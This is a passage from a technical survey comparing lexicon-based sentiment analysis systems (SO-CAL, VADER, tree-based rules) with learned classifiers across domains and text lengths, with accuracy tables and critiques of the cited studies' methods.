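SO-CAL's accuracy in its best and worst categories differs by 26 points in Epinions 1 and 16 points in Epinions 2. Some of this is chance, because each category has only 50 reviews. If SO-CAL's true accuracy were 80% in every category, the best and worst of eight samples of that size would still differ by about 16 points on average. The Epinions 2 results alone are therefore consistent with SO-CAL being equally accurate in all eight categories.

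The combined figures indicate that SO-CAL is probably better at reviews of some products than others. With 100 reviews per category, chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points, but the actual spread is 19. SO-CAL scored at least 90% on computer reviews in both collections, and never above 76% on book or hotel reviews. Still, 100 reviews per category are too few to measure the differences precisely.

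The lexicon may suit computers better than books, or book reviews may simply be harder to classify. Aue and Gamon's in-domain classifiers also did much better on some domains than on others. Finding out which explanation is right would require a classifier trained on each of the eight categories, and 50 or 100 reviews are too few to train one.

Taboada and colleagues suggest that product reviews cause trouble partly because a reviewer may state a fact, such as the range of a cordless phone or the leg room in the back of a car, and leave the reader to judge it. SO-CAL misses such criticism, which may be why it usually did worse on negative product reviews than on positive ones.

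### Sentences, comments and headlines

All four collections consist of reviews, so they are a limited test of how well SO-CAL copes with new domains. Taboada and colleagues also tried it on much shorter texts of other kinds:

- sentences expressing opinions in the MPQA corpus (Multi-Perspective Question Answering), which consists mostly of news articles
- comments from the social network MySpace
- sentences from news and blogs, which Andreevskaia and Bergler had collected for a system of their own
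- news headlines that annotators had scored from −100 to +100

They used only texts labelled positive or negative, so SO-CAL was not tested on neutral ones. They also reported results for headlines that scored at least 50 in either direction, listed in the table as "strong headlines". All figures except the number of texts are percentages.

| Texts | Number | No dictionary word | SO-CAL accuracy | Majority baseline | Accuracy on texts with a dictionary word |
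|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA sentences | 1,874 | 28.6 | 73.6 | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| MySpace comments | 83 | 21.1 | 81.9 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| News sentences | 788 | 25.3 | 71.6 | 50.0 | 77.8 |
| Blog sentences | 802 | 21.7 | 75.3 | 50.0 | 82.3 |
| All headlines | 994 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 79.8 |
| Strong headlines | 410 | 44.0 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 89.0 |

SO-CAL beat the majority baseline on every set, by margins ranging from 9 points on MPQA and all headlines to 25 points on blogs. MySpace had the highest accuracy and one of the smaller margins because 71% of its comments were positive. The MySpace set has only 83 comments, so SO-CAL's advantage there is nine comments.

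Accuracy also depended on which texts were included. It was 12 points higher on the strong headlines than on all headlines, although the source and the system were the same. Taboada and colleagues also kept only the MySpace comments with strong emotion. The spread in accuracy across this table therefore reflects both the domain and how clearly the texts expressed sentiment.

The biggest problem with short texts is that many contain no words from SO-CAL's dictionary. This was true of between 21% and 54% of the short texts, while SO-CAL gave a score of zero to only 4 of the 2,400 camera reviews. Taboada and colleagues think this is mainly due to the texts' length, which is plausible. By Brooke's count, a film review contains 64 sentiment words on average and a camera review 26. SO-CAL can miss many of these and still label the review correctly, but a headline may contain only one sentiment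 word.

SO-CAL normally makes no decision when a text's score is zero. In this test, it assigned every text without a dictionary word to the most common class in the collection, or to "positive" if the classes were equally common. Someone with unlabelled comments wouldn't know which class was more common, so their accuracy could be lower than reported.

SO-CAL correctly classifies 79.4% of the MPQA sentences that have a dictionary word, and these make up 71.4% of all the sentences. If it tossed a coin for the other 28.6%, its overall accuracy would fall to 71.0%, with 56.7 points from the sentences with a dictionary word and 14.3 from the coin tosses. The same calculation gives 72.6% on MySpace, 70.8% on news, 75.3% on blogs, 63.7% on all headlines and 71.8% on strong headlines.

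So knowing the most common class added about 9 points on MySpace but no more than 3 on any other set. On the full set of headlines, guessing at random would have been slightly better, because most headlines were negative but most of those without a dictionary word were positive.

Taboada and colleagues emphasise the last column, where SO-CAL scores between 78% and 82% on everything except the strong headlines. They call these results strikingly similar to those on full reviews, and this similarity is the best evidence in the article that the dictionary's values hold outside reviews. "Terrible" seems to mean much the same in a blog as in a hotel review. But the column leaves out the texts that SO-CAL couldn't handle, which were a fifth of the MySpace comments and more than half of the headlines. Someone who needs a label for every text gets the lower accuracies, which are much less consistent.

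### Other dictionaries under the same rules

If lexicons in general worked well across domains, other lexicons should do about as well as SO-CAL's. Taboada and colleagues ran five of them through the same program on the four review collections:

- The Subjectivity dictionary has over 8,000 entries, marked as weak or strong signs of opinion.
- The General Inquirer is a hand-made dictionary from the 1960s with positive and negative tags.
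- SentiWordNet has automatic scores for the word senses in WordNet, a large lexical database.
- The "Google" dictionary comes from Taboada, Anthony and Voll (2006), in *Methods for Creating Semantic Orientation Dictionaries*, who scored adjectives by how often a search engine found them together with words of known polarity.
- The "Maryland" dictionary, by Mohammad, Dunne and Dorr (2009), has about 70,000 words and phrases from a thesaurus.

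The first two columns of figures below show accuracy over all the reviews. The last shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst collections when the rules are used.

| Dictionary | Words alone | With rules | Spread with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-CAL | 66.0 | 78.7 | 3.9 |
| Subjectivity | 66.5 | 72.0 | 11.8 |
| General Inquirer | 64.2 | 68.0 | 8.1 |
| SentiWordNet | 61.5 | 65.0 | 5.1 |
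| Google | 59.3 | 63.0 | 7.8 |
| Maryland | 58.2 | 62.7 | 9.4 |

SentiWordNet's accuracy with rules seems to be for version 1.0, although Taboada and colleagues say they used version 3.0. Version 3.0 reached 69.0% in a separate test.

None of the other five dictionaries was as accurate as SO-CAL or as consistent across domains. The best of them, the Subjectivity dictionary, scored 77% on cameras but only 65% on films. Using a lexicon therefore doesn't guarantee consistent accuracy across domains, and SO-CAL's results can't be assumed to hold for symbolic systems in general.

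Without the rules, the Subjectivity dictionary was slightly more accurate than SO-CAL's. The rules raised accuracy by 13 points with SO-CAL's dictionary and by fewer than 6 with the Subjectivity dictionary. Taboada and colleagues think SO-CAL benefits more because its ten-point scale gives the rules finer values to work with. When they reduced its values to +2 and −2 and simplified the rules to match, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.1%.

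Another likely reason is that the rules were tuned with SO-CAL's own dictionary. The Maryland dictionary has far more negative words than positive ones, so when SO-CAL used it and gave negatives extra weight, it labelled almost every review negative. That rule had to be turned off. With similar tuning, the other dictionaries might have come closer to SO-CAL's own.

In *Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Khoo and Johnkhan (2018) independently tested SO-CAL's dictionary without its program. They counted positive and negative words in Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with a simple rule for negation. SO-CAL's dictionary scored 73.6%, the Subjectivity dictionary 73.5%, and Hu and Liu's lexicon, built from product reviews, 75.7%. SO-CAL's dictionary is therefore a good one, but much of its lead in the table depends on SO-CAL's rules.

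Khoo and Johnkhan then used labelled reviews to fit a weight for each type of word, such as strongly negative adjectives, which raised the score of SO-CAL's dictionary to 77.0%. A support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier trained on the same five kinds of product scored 84% and 83%. With plenty of labelled reviews from the target domain, a learned classifier is still the better choice.

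A dictionary's size mattered less than its quality. The Maryland dictionary was the largest and the least accurate, because it gives a polarity to neutral words such as "book", "cotton" and "year". The Google dictionary also gives neutral words a polarity. In Brooke's examples, it scores "genealogical" at +5.1 and "amusing" at −1.5.

Even well-chosen additions to the dictionary can lower accuracy. When Taboada and colleagues added 228 sentiment words they had found in 50 new film reviews to an earlier version of SO-CAL, its accuracy on film reviews fell by 4 points. They suspect that rarer words mostly describe what happens in a film and reveal little about whether the reviewer liked it.

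The trade-off may be different for short texts. A long film review contains dozens of dictionary words, so adding more to the dictionary can add noise. A headline with no dictionary words can't be scored, so adding words can't make its result worse. Khoo and Johnkhan's lexicon has about 10,000 positive and negative words, twice as many as SO-CAL's, and reached 69% on the same set of headlines, compared with SO-CAL's 62%. Their scoring method was also different, so the extra words may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is possible that no single dictionary size is best for both headlines and long reviews.

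### What the results imply about learned classifiers

Taboada and colleagues acknowledge that some learned classifiers are more accurate than SO-CAL within a single domain. On film reviews, for example, Pang and Lee had reached 87% with a classifier trained on the same collection, compared with SO-CAL's 76%. They write that their results suggest a lexicon-based system could outperform learned and hybrid methods across domains, but that "further research would be necessary to establish this point conclusively". Papers that cite the article for the robustness of symbolic systems tend to omit this caveat.

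The caution was justified, because the SO-CAL article relied on published results for learned classifiers instead of running one. Brooke's thesis does include an SVM. Trained and tested on Epinions 1 by cross-validation, it scored 76.5%, compared with 80.3% for SO-CAL, and on Epinions 2 it scored 71.5%, compared with 79.8%. The training and test reviews covered the same eight categories, so this didn't test transfer to a new domain. The SVM was trained on only 360 reviews at a time, and Brooke attributes its weak performance to the small and varied training set. The result shows that a lexicon can outperform a learned classifier when labelled text is scarce, even without a change of domain.

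SO-CAL can be roughly compared with Aue and Gamon's transferred classifiers, because their 2,000 film reviews appear to come from the same collection as SO-CAL's 1,900. SO-CAL scored 76%, while the best SVM they trained on another domain and tested on films reached 72%. SO-CAL had an advantage, since its dictionary and settings were both based partly on film reviews. With the same rules, the other five dictionaries scored between 62% and 67% on these films, higher than the classifiers trained on survey comments but lower than the one trained on book reviews.

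## Symbolic and learned systems on the same test sets

Aue and Gamon's classifiers are hard to compare with SO-CAL because nobody ran them in the same experiment. In *When Specialists and Generalists Work Together*, Andreevskaia and Bergler (2008) ran symbolic and learned systems on the same sentences. They expected a lexicon to do worse than a classifier trained on the target domain, but possibly better than one trained on another domain.

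### A WordNet lexicon and small SVMs

A program built most of their lexicon. It started from adjectives that people had marked as positive or negative, then looked for related words in WordNet's synonym sets and definitions. Because a single run could easily make errors, they repeated the process 58 times from different starting adjectives. For each word, they subtracted the number of runs that labeled it negative from the number that labeled it positive. An S-shaped function turned this net count into a value between −1 and +1. With their settings, a net count of 1 becomes 0, 8 becomes 0.5, and 15 or more becomes 1.

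They also added the positive and negative words in the General Inquirer that the runs had missed, for a total of about 11,000 words. A sentence's score is the sum of its words' values, as in SO-CAL with all its rules turned off.

The learned classifiers were SVMs with unigram features. Andreevskaia and Bergler trained one on each of four sets of sentences: 1,066 from film reviews, 800 from newspapers, 800 from blogs and 1,200 from product reviews. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its last row gives the average for the three SVMs trained on other domains.

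| System | Films | News | Blogs | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 57.5 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| SVM, in-domain | 68.5 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 76.9 |
| Best out-of-domain SVM | 55.8 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Average out-of-domain SVM | 54.8 | 53.7 | 55.2 | 59.0 |

The lexicon beat the best out-of-domain SVM by 1.7 to 7 points on films, news and blogs, and lost by 1.4 points on products. With test sets this small, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences on films and products could easily be chance. The differences on news and blogs are probably real. Choosing the best SVM also requires labelled sentences from the target domain, and the lexicon beat the SVM in 11 of the 12 pairings of training and test domains.

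Andreevskaia and Bergler describe the lexicon's performance as "bounded but stable". It averaged only 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its spread over the four domains was 5.8 points, compared with 15.4 for the in-domain SVMs. The best out-of-domain SVMs had an even smaller spread, 4.9 points, but only because none of them did much better than guessing.

Both systems were weak examples of their kind. On almost the same news and blog sentences, SO-CAL later scored 72% and 75%, around ten points higher than even the in-domain SVMs. The SVMs had very little training data. When Andreevskaia and Bergler trained a naive Bayes classifier on all 10,662 of their film sentences instead of a tenth of them, its in-domain accuracy rose from 60.2% to 77.4%. More training data might also have helped the transferred classifiers, but the experiment didn't test this.

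### Long reviews and single sentences

In a separate experiment, Andreevskaia and Bergler used only film reviews and varied the length of the texts. They trained naive Bayes classifiers with unigram features on 2,002 full reviews and on the 10,662 sentences, and tested each classifier on both kinds of text.

| Trained on | Tested on full reviews | Tested on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 81.1 | 69.0 |
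| Sentences | 66.8 | 77.4 |

The classifier trained on full reviews scored 12 points lower on sentences than on full reviews, and the one trained on sentences scored almost 11 points lower on full reviews than on sentences. The transfer drops, which compare classifiers on the same test set, were 8.4 points on sentences and 14.3 on full reviews. Aue and Gamon's film classifier had a transfer drop of 9 points on book reviews. So a change of length within film reviews can lower a learned classifier's accuracy about as much as a change of topic can.

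The sentences also came from a different source, the website Rotten Tomatoes. Each one took its label from the verdict of the whole review, even if the sentence itself was neutral or mixed. Some of the loss may therefore come from the source and the labels rather than the length.

Still, text length probably matters, because a sentence, like the headlines SO-CAL scored, may contain only one sign of sentiment. Longer n-grams make this worse because each one is less likely to appear in the training data. Bigrams did better than unigrams on full reviews (83.7% against 81.1%) but worse on sentences (73.9% against 77.4%).

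With trigrams, the classifier trained on full reviews scored 64.1% on sentences, and the one trained on sentences scored 65.4%. The transfer drop was only 1.3 points because trigrams did poorly even when the classifier was trained on sentences. Judged by transfer drop alone, trigrams would look like the most robust of the three feature sets, although they performed worst.

The results of this experiment suggest that some of the losses that Aue and Gamon measured between reviews and survey comments came from length.

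### Combining a lexicon with a learned classifier

Andreevskaia and Bergler also combined the two kinds of system, because they tended to make different mistakes. In one test, they trained a classifier on 400 product-review sentences and tested it on another 400. Its positive labels were correct 89.3% of the time, but its negative labels only 55.5%. The lexicon was more reliable on negative labels, which were correct 81.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for positive ones.

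The ensemble gives each system one weight for its positive labels and another for its negative ones. Each weight depends on how far the system's precision, the share of those labels that are right, exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. In the figures above, the learned classifier's precision on positive labels exceeds 50% by 39.3 points and the lexicon's by 19.3, so their weights, scaled to add up to 100%, are 67% and 33%. For negative labels, the weights are 15% for the learned classifier and 85% for the lexicon.

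If each system simply cast a vote with these weights, the lexicon would win every disagreement, and the ensemble would give the same labels as the lexicon alone. So either the strength of each system's score also matters, or the weights in the actual runs were different. Andreevskaia and Bergler calculated the weights on the training sentences, where a learned classifier usually looks more precise than it is on new ones.

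The next table gives the results in per cent. The learned classifiers had only small training sets from the target domain, to imitate the situation of a user with little labelled text.

| System | News | Films | Blogs | Products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 67.8 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| Learned classifier | 53.2 | 53.5 | 51.1 | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble | 73.3 | 62.1 | 70.9 | 78.0 | 71.1 |

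The ensemble beat both of its members in every domain, and beat the lexicon by about 10 points on average. Its 78% on products is surprisingly good. If the two systems made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 48% of the sentences, and the ensemble would have to choose the correct label for nearly nine in ten of those to reach 78%. Andreevskaia and Bergler observed that the systems rarely make the same mistake, which lowers the required rate, but even with no shared mistakes the ensemble would need to be right in 73% of disagreements.

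Aue and Gamon's ensemble combined only learned classifiers, which could all lack the same words. A general lexicon contains many words that are missing from a small training set. But both ensembles need some labelled text from the target domain, so a user who has none cannot use either.

### VADER on tweets and other texts

Six years later, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) made a much stronger claim for a symbolic system, VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning). It is a lexicon with a few rules, designed for social media. Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 candidate words from existing lexicons, along with emoticons, slang and abbreviations such as "LOL". Ten people rated each candidate from −4 to +4. Candidates were dropped if their average rating was zero or the raters disagreed a lot, which left about 7,500. "Good" has an average rating of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

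VADER's five rules cover exclamation marks, capital letters, intensifiers, negation and the word "but". The rule for "but" halves the sentiment before it and adds 50% to the sentiment after it. "The plot is great, but the script is horrible" therefore scores

3.1 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 1.5 = −2.2,

where a plain sum would be +0.6.

Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on 4,200 tweets, 10,605 sentences from film reviews, 3,708 from product reviews and 5,190 from *New York Times* opinion articles. Twenty people rated every text. For comparison, they trained naive Bayes, maximum entropy and SVM models on half of each collection, then tested them on the other half and on the other three collections. (Maximum entropy is a linear classifier, also known as logistic regression, that sets all its weights together.)

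On three of the four collections, VADER did at least as well as the models trained on the same collection. Such models are harder to beat than transferred classifiers, and these results suggest that users had little reason to label new text for those three domains.

But the learned models were not very strong baselines, since they were trained on between about 1,900 and 5,300 short texts. Some SVMs also failed to run on the film and newspaper collections, even on a machine with 94 gigabytes of memory. The problem was probably in the set-up, because a linear SVM needs very little memory for a few thousand sentences if the program stores only the n-grams that occur in each one.

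VADER's accuracy also varies a lot by domain. Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues (2015) ran it on the same four collections as part of a larger benchmark, *SentiBench*, and reported the scores in a supplement, *Full Results of Prediction Performance*. They removed neutral texts and calculated accuracy only on the texts that a tool labelled positive or negative. The last two columns below show what the accuracy would be if a coin toss decided the texts that the tool left undecided, as in the calculation for SO-CAL's short texts. All figures are percentages.

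| Collection | Labelled by VADER | Accuracy on those | VADER with coin toss | SO-CAL with coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 94.4 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 75.4 |
| Product reviews | 71.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Newspaper opinion | 65.2 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| Film reviews | 84.1 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 69.7 |

VADER's accuracy differs by 33 points between tweets and film reviews. SO-CAL does far worse than VADER on the tweets but a little better on the other test sets, and its accuracy varies by only 10 points.

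The tweets favoured VADER in several ways. Hutto and Gilbert found its rules by studying 800 tweets, and set the strength of most of the rules by having people rate altered versions of 30 other tweets. The test set also includes 200 tweets invented to check the effects of punctuation, capitals and grammar, and these look like the altered tweets that people rated.

Yet the tweets also seem unusually easy. AFINN, another lexicon for Twitter, scored 96% on the ones it labelled when Ribeiro and colleagues ran it with VADER's rules. On seven other collections of tweets, AFINN scored between 71% and 87%, and VADER between 69% and 87%. So VADER's 99% is weak evidence of its accuracy on tweets in general, and its drop on the other collections is a loss between datasets within one domain.

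Hutto and Gilbert report that VADER scored an F1 of 0.96 on their set of tweets, compared with 0.84 for individual people. The correct answer for each tweet was the average of 20 people's ratings, so one person's unusual reading counted as an error. VADER's word values are also averages, each taken from ten people's ratings, which gives it an advantage at predicting an average.

VADER's lead over other lexicons depends on the measure. According to the documentation of sentibank, which distributes sentiment lexicons, VADER had a higher F1 than seven other lexicons on all four collections. Hutto and Gilbert ran every lexicon with VADER's rules, which may have suited VADER's own word values best. Ribeiro and colleagues found that Hu and Liu's lexicon with the same rules was more accurate than VADER on film reviews, product reviews and newspaper text, but left more texts undecided.

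### Twenty-four tools in SentiBench

SentiBench covers 24 ready-made tools and 18 collections of short English texts, including tweets, reviews and comments on news sites, YouTube and TED talks. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to test tools as people used them, without new training, so they left out most learned classifiers, which needed labelled data or had no trained version to download.

Three of the tools are mainly learned classifiers:

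- Sentiment140 combines naive Bayes, maximum entropy and an SVM. Its developers trained it on a huge number of tweets, using emoticons as labels.
- SASA is a naive Bayes classifier for tweets about the 2012 US presidential election.
- Stanford's recursive neural network learned from film-review sentences, like the network that Vilares and colleagues tested. It combines words in the order given by a sentence's grammatical structure.

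Individual tools' rankings varied widely between test sets. VADER ranked first on its own tweets but eleventh on another set of tweets and thirteenth on comments from the BBC. Umigon, a symbolic tool for tweets, ranked first on five Twitter collections in a test that included neutral texts, but eighteenth on the *New York Times* collection.

Ribeiro and colleagues used Friedman's test to check whether the tools kept their ranks across datasets. Its statistic is

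F = 12 / [rc(c + 1)] · Σ Rⱼ² − 3r(c + 1),

where r is the number of datasets, c is the number of tools and Rⱼ is the sum of tool j's ranks. If every dataset put the tools in a random order, F would be about c − 1, or 23. It was 275.6 without neutral texts, far above the significance threshold of 35.2.

They interpret this as evidence that no tool has a consistent rank, but it is closer to evidence that ranks are consistent. F is large when tools rank similarly across datasets. Dividing it by r(c − 1) gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Here W is 0.67, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.65 between two datasets. Some of the agreement comes from tools that did badly everywhere, such as a lexicon that labelled almost every text positive. Rankings on one dataset were therefore a useful guide to rankings on another, though not a reliable one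 for any particular tool.

Another weakness of the rankings is that, when neutral texts are excluded, they count only the texts that each tool labels, so a tool can rank higher by leaving difficult texts unlabelled. The top-ranked tool, SentiStrength, labelled just 29% of the texts on average. The table below instead assigns each unlabelled text a label by coin toss. It gives each tool's average, lowest and highest accuracy over the 18 datasets, and the spread, all calculated from the full results.

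| Tool | Kind | Texts labelled | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | Symbolic | 82 | 73.5 | 61.6 | 96.3 | 34.7 |
| SO-CAL | Symbolic | 73 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 78.8 | 15.6 |
| Hu and Liu's lexicon | Symbolic | 70 | 70.6 | 63.9 | 80.7 | 16.8 |
| Sentiment140 | Learned | 39 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 73.8 | 20.3 |
| Stanford network | Learned | 87 | 63.3 | 41.8 | 86.3 | 44.5 |
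| SASA | Learned | 60 | 59.1 | 53.3 | 68.1 | 14.8 |

The symbolic tools were not consistently steadier than the learned ones across the test sets. SASA had the smallest spread, mostly because it was never very accurate, and the Stanford network had the largest. VADER had the second largest spread, which would fall to about 20 points without its own tweets.

The difference in average score is clearer, with all three symbolic tools above 70% and none of the learned ones reaching 65%. Scoring unlabelled texts as coin tosses is probably unfair to Sentiment140, which was right on 84% of the texts it labelled and might have guessed better than chance on the rest. The choice of datasets also favoured symbolic tools, since ten of the 18 came from the developers of VADER and SentiStrength.

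The most useful comparison for transfer is between SO-CAL and the Stanford network, because the network's training domain, film reviews, is known and included in the benchmark. On the two collections of film-review sentences, the network scored 80% and 83%, while SO-CAL scored about 70% on both. The network's developers built and tested it on one of these collections. On the other 16 datasets, the network averaged 61% and SO-CAL averaged 71%, and SO-CAL scored higher on 13 of them.

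Many of the network's errors came from labelling too many texts negative. In one set of tweets, it correctly identified 97% of the negative tweets but only 20% of the positive ones. Its three lowest scores, all below 50%, were on collections with far more positive texts than negative. Its highest score was on the BBC comments, where 87% of the texts with a polarity were negative and labelling every text negative would have scored slightly higher. The wide spread in its scores therefore partly reflects differences in class balance, which can change between datasets even when the language doesn't.

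These results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about learned classifiers. The SentiBench results predate large pretrained networks such as RoBERTa, and Andreevskaia and Bergler trained each of their SVMs on only about a thousand sentences. The results for symbolic tools are less dated, because the tools' lexicons and rules still work the same way.

### Later tests

A small Dutch study with a similar design, *Domain independence of Machine Learning and lexicon based methods in sentiment analysis* (Xhymshiti, 2020), compared an SVM with the lexicon-based tool Pattern on product and clothing reviews from an online shop and on a small collection of people's life memories. Pattern could do as well as the SVM when good labelled data from the target domain was missing. This agrees with the English results and extends them to Dutch and to personal memories.

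*Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools* (Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues, 2021) tested six tools on five datasets to see whether they gave the same label to texts with the same meaning. Three were symbolic, including VADER, and three were neural networks, including Stanford's. These texts differ only in wording, which is a smaller change than a new domain.

One example uses eight short texts about US restrictions on Chinese technology, in three groups of paraphrases. People judged five of the texts negative and three positive. The Stanford network got four right and SentiWordNet got six, but each gave different labels to paraphrases in two of the groups. VADER was consistent but got none right, because it labeled all eight texts neutral.

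Eight texts chosen as an illustration can't be used to rank the tools. In the full study, Mammar Kouadri and colleagues found that tools based on machine learning, lexicons and rules could all give a text and its paraphrase different labels.

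## Syntactic rules against a neural network: Vilares and colleagues

In a 2017 comparison, Vilares and colleagues tested their own symbolic system against a learned model, the Stanford network that Socher and colleagues published in 2013. The symbolic system uses a sentence's grammar to determine which words a "not" or a "very" affects. The Stanford network was also tested in SentiBench, where it did well on film sentences and poorly on most other texts.

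### Rules on a dependency tree

The system first runs a dependency parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "very good", for example, "very" depends on "good". The links form a tree, usually with the main verb at the top, and each link has a type, such as subject or negation. The system then gives each word a score from a lexicon, which for English is SO-CAL's dictionary.

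A syntactic tree helps when word order is misleading. *Dancing in the syntax forest* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Imran and colleagues, 2024) compares "This phone is expensive, and it's not at all good" with "This phone is good, and it's not at all expensive". SentiStrength, a symbolic tool with simple rules for neighbouring words, gives both sentences the same result. In a tree, each "not" belongs to its own clause. The tree also separates two uses of "huge", which intensifies "problems" in "I have huge problems" but has its own score in "The house is huge".

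Vilares and colleagues call their rules compositional operations. Each one has five parts:

- a transformation, which is the change it makes to a score
- a trigger, the condition that a word must meet to start the operation
- the number of levels the operation climbs from that word
- a priority, which settles the order when several operations reach the same place
- a scope, which says what the operation changes once it gets there.

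There are two transformations. Weighting multiplies a score σ by 1 + β. Shifting moves it by α towards the opposite polarity, as in SO-CAL's rule for negation. The English system uses four kinds of operation:

| Trigger | Transformation | Levels | Priority | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifier | Multiply by 1 + β, with β from the lexicon | 1 | 3 | The word it depends on, or an adjective attached to that word |
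| Negator | Shift by 4 | 1 | 2 | The word it depends on, or a branch below that word |
| "But" | Multiply by 0.75 | 1 | 1 | The nearest branch to the left with a non-zero score |
| "If" | Multiply by 0 | 2 | 3 | The conditional clause |

When a scope lists alternatives, the system takes the first one that has a score to change. It works from the bottom of the tree to the top. At each word, it applies the operations due at that word, passes the rest further up, and adds the scores of the branches below.

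Their worked example is "He is not very handsome, but he has something that I really like":

1. "Handsome" has a score of 4. "Very" depends on it and raises the score to 4 × 1.25 = 5.
2. "Like" has a score of 1, and "really" raises it to 1.15.
3. "Not" and "but" both depend on "is", so their operations meet there. Negation has the higher priority. "Is" has no score, so the shift applies to the branch with "handsome": 5 − 4 = 1.
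4. "But" weakens the same branch: 1 × 0.75 = 0.75.
5. The sentence scores 0.75 + 1.15 = 1.90, which is positive.

The priorities affect the result. If the "but" rule were applied before the "not" rule, the first branch would score 5 × 0.75 − 4 = −0.25 instead of 0.75.

Nobody fitted these rules to texts with sentiment labels, but the parser is a learned model, trained on sentences with hand-checked trees, so it could still misparse unfamiliar text and cause sentiment errors. Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues found that the system works well despite quite a lot of parsing errors. They tried four parsers, which got between 88% and 92% of links right, and found no significant difference in sentiment accuracy on any of three corpora. When they retrained one parser on fewer trees, the system reached its normal accuracy with 5% to 10% of the usual number.

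### The same dictionary under SO-CAL's rules

The system uses SO-CAL's dictionary, so comparing the two is mostly a comparison of their rules. Vilares and colleagues used the 400 mixed reviews known as Epinions 1 in the SO-CAL article, and 2,000 long film reviews from the collection that supplied SO-CAL's 1,900 film reviews. The table gives each system's accuracy in per cent as rules are added.

| Rules in use | SO-CAL, mixed | Tree rules, mixed | SO-CAL, films | Tree rules, films |
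|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 65.50 | 65.00 | 68.05 | 67.77 |
| + negation | 67.75 | 71.75 | 70.10 | 71.85 |
| + intensifiers | 69.25 | 74.25 | 73.47 | 74.00 |
| + irrealis | 71.00 | 73.75 | 74.95 | 74.10 |

Most of the advantage comes from negation. On the mixed reviews, the tree rule for negation raised accuracy by 6.75 points, while SO-CAL's backward search raised it by 2.25. The rule for "if" is much cruder than SO-CAL's treatment of irrealis, and it lowered accuracy on these reviews by half a point.

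The table leaves out SO-CAL's last two rules, the extra weight on negative expressions and the discount for repetition. With them, SO-CAL scores 80.3% on the mixed reviews and 76.4% on films, more than the tree rules score on either. So Vilares and colleagues show that using a tree works better for negation than searching backward, but not that their system is more accurate than the full SO-CAL. Their system could also give negative expressions extra weight, since that needs no parse, but they report no result with it.

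SentiStrength scored 66.00% on the mixed reviews and 56.90% on the film reviews. Its developers designed it for short social media texts, so long reviews are hard for it, even with the long-review setting that Vilares and colleagues used.

The operations refer mainly to grammatical relations, so adapting them to another language mostly requires a parser, a lexicon and short lists of words such as negators. On 400 Spanish reviews, the system scored 75.75%, the same as an earlier system with rules written specifically for Spanish. The Spanish SO-CAL scored 74.50% and SentiStrength scored 73.00%. With only 400 reviews, these differences are too small to rank the systems.

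The German test is larger, with 2,000 Amazon reviews. None of the three researchers knew German. The system used SentiStrength's German dictionary and scored 72.75%, against 69.95% for SentiStrength itself. The rules added 3 points to the score for words alone, compared with almost 13 in Spanish.

### The comparison with the network

Vilares and colleagues compared the network with their system on 1,821 test sentences from the network's film-review corpus and on the two collections of full reviews. All three test sets are about half positive.

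| Test set | Network | Tree rules |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (the network's own corpus) | 85.40 | 75.07 |
| Mixed product reviews | 62.00 | 73.75 |
| Long film reviews | 63.80 | 74.10 |

The network was 10 points ahead on its own corpus and 10 to 12 points behind on the other two. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with only 400 mixed reviews. The network's spread is 23.4 points, while the tree rules' is 1.3.

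The dictionary alone was much less steady, scoring 73.75% on the sentences, 65.00% on the mixed reviews and 67.77% on the long film reviews, a spread of almost 9 points. In a later run on the same corpora, Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues found that the rules together added about 1 point on sentences, 4 on long film reviews and 9 on mixed reviews. The rules helped most where the dictionary did worst, which made the full system's accuracy so even. One reason may be that lowering the scores of negated praise partly corrects the positive bias of plain word counts.

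Some of the dictionary's words came from the mixed reviews, but this probably gave SO-CAL only a small advantage, since it did equally well on Epinions 2.

### Why the network did badly on film reviews

The network was trained on film reviews, so a change of topic can't explain its 63.80% accuracy on long film reviews. Its accuracy was only 1.8 points lower on the mixed reviews, which cover hotels, computers and other products as well as films, and that difference is within the margin of error. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy therefore occurred even when the topic stayed the same.

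The length of the texts is a more likely cause. The network gives each sentence one of five labels, from very negative to very positive, but does not label whole reviews. Vilares and colleagues tried to run it on full reviews, but it ran out of memory on a server with 128 gigabytes, so they ran it on each sentence separately and counted the labels. "Very positive" and "very negative" counted double, neutral labels counted as zero, and they classified ties as negative.

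Suppose a reviewer describes a grim plot in four sentences, which the network labels negative, and ends with "A masterpiece", which it labels very positive. The four negative sentences count for four and the very positive one counts for two, so the review comes out negative even if the network labelled every sentence sensibly.

Counting sentence labels should help if they are even weakly related to the reviewer's verdict. If each of 25 sentences had an independent 60% chance of matching the verdict, the majority would be right for about 85% of reviews. The network's 63.80% therefore suggests that many sentences carry little information about the verdict, or that the errors within a review tend to go in the same direction. The SentiBench results support the second explanation, at least in part, because the network labelled too many texts negative there. A slight bias on each sentence can easily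 decide the count for a long review.

The rule for ties probably isn't to blame. Vilares and colleagues also tried calling ties positive and counting strong labels only once, and got similar or worse results. They needed the test reviews' labels to choose the best of these methods, so this part of the design favoured the network.

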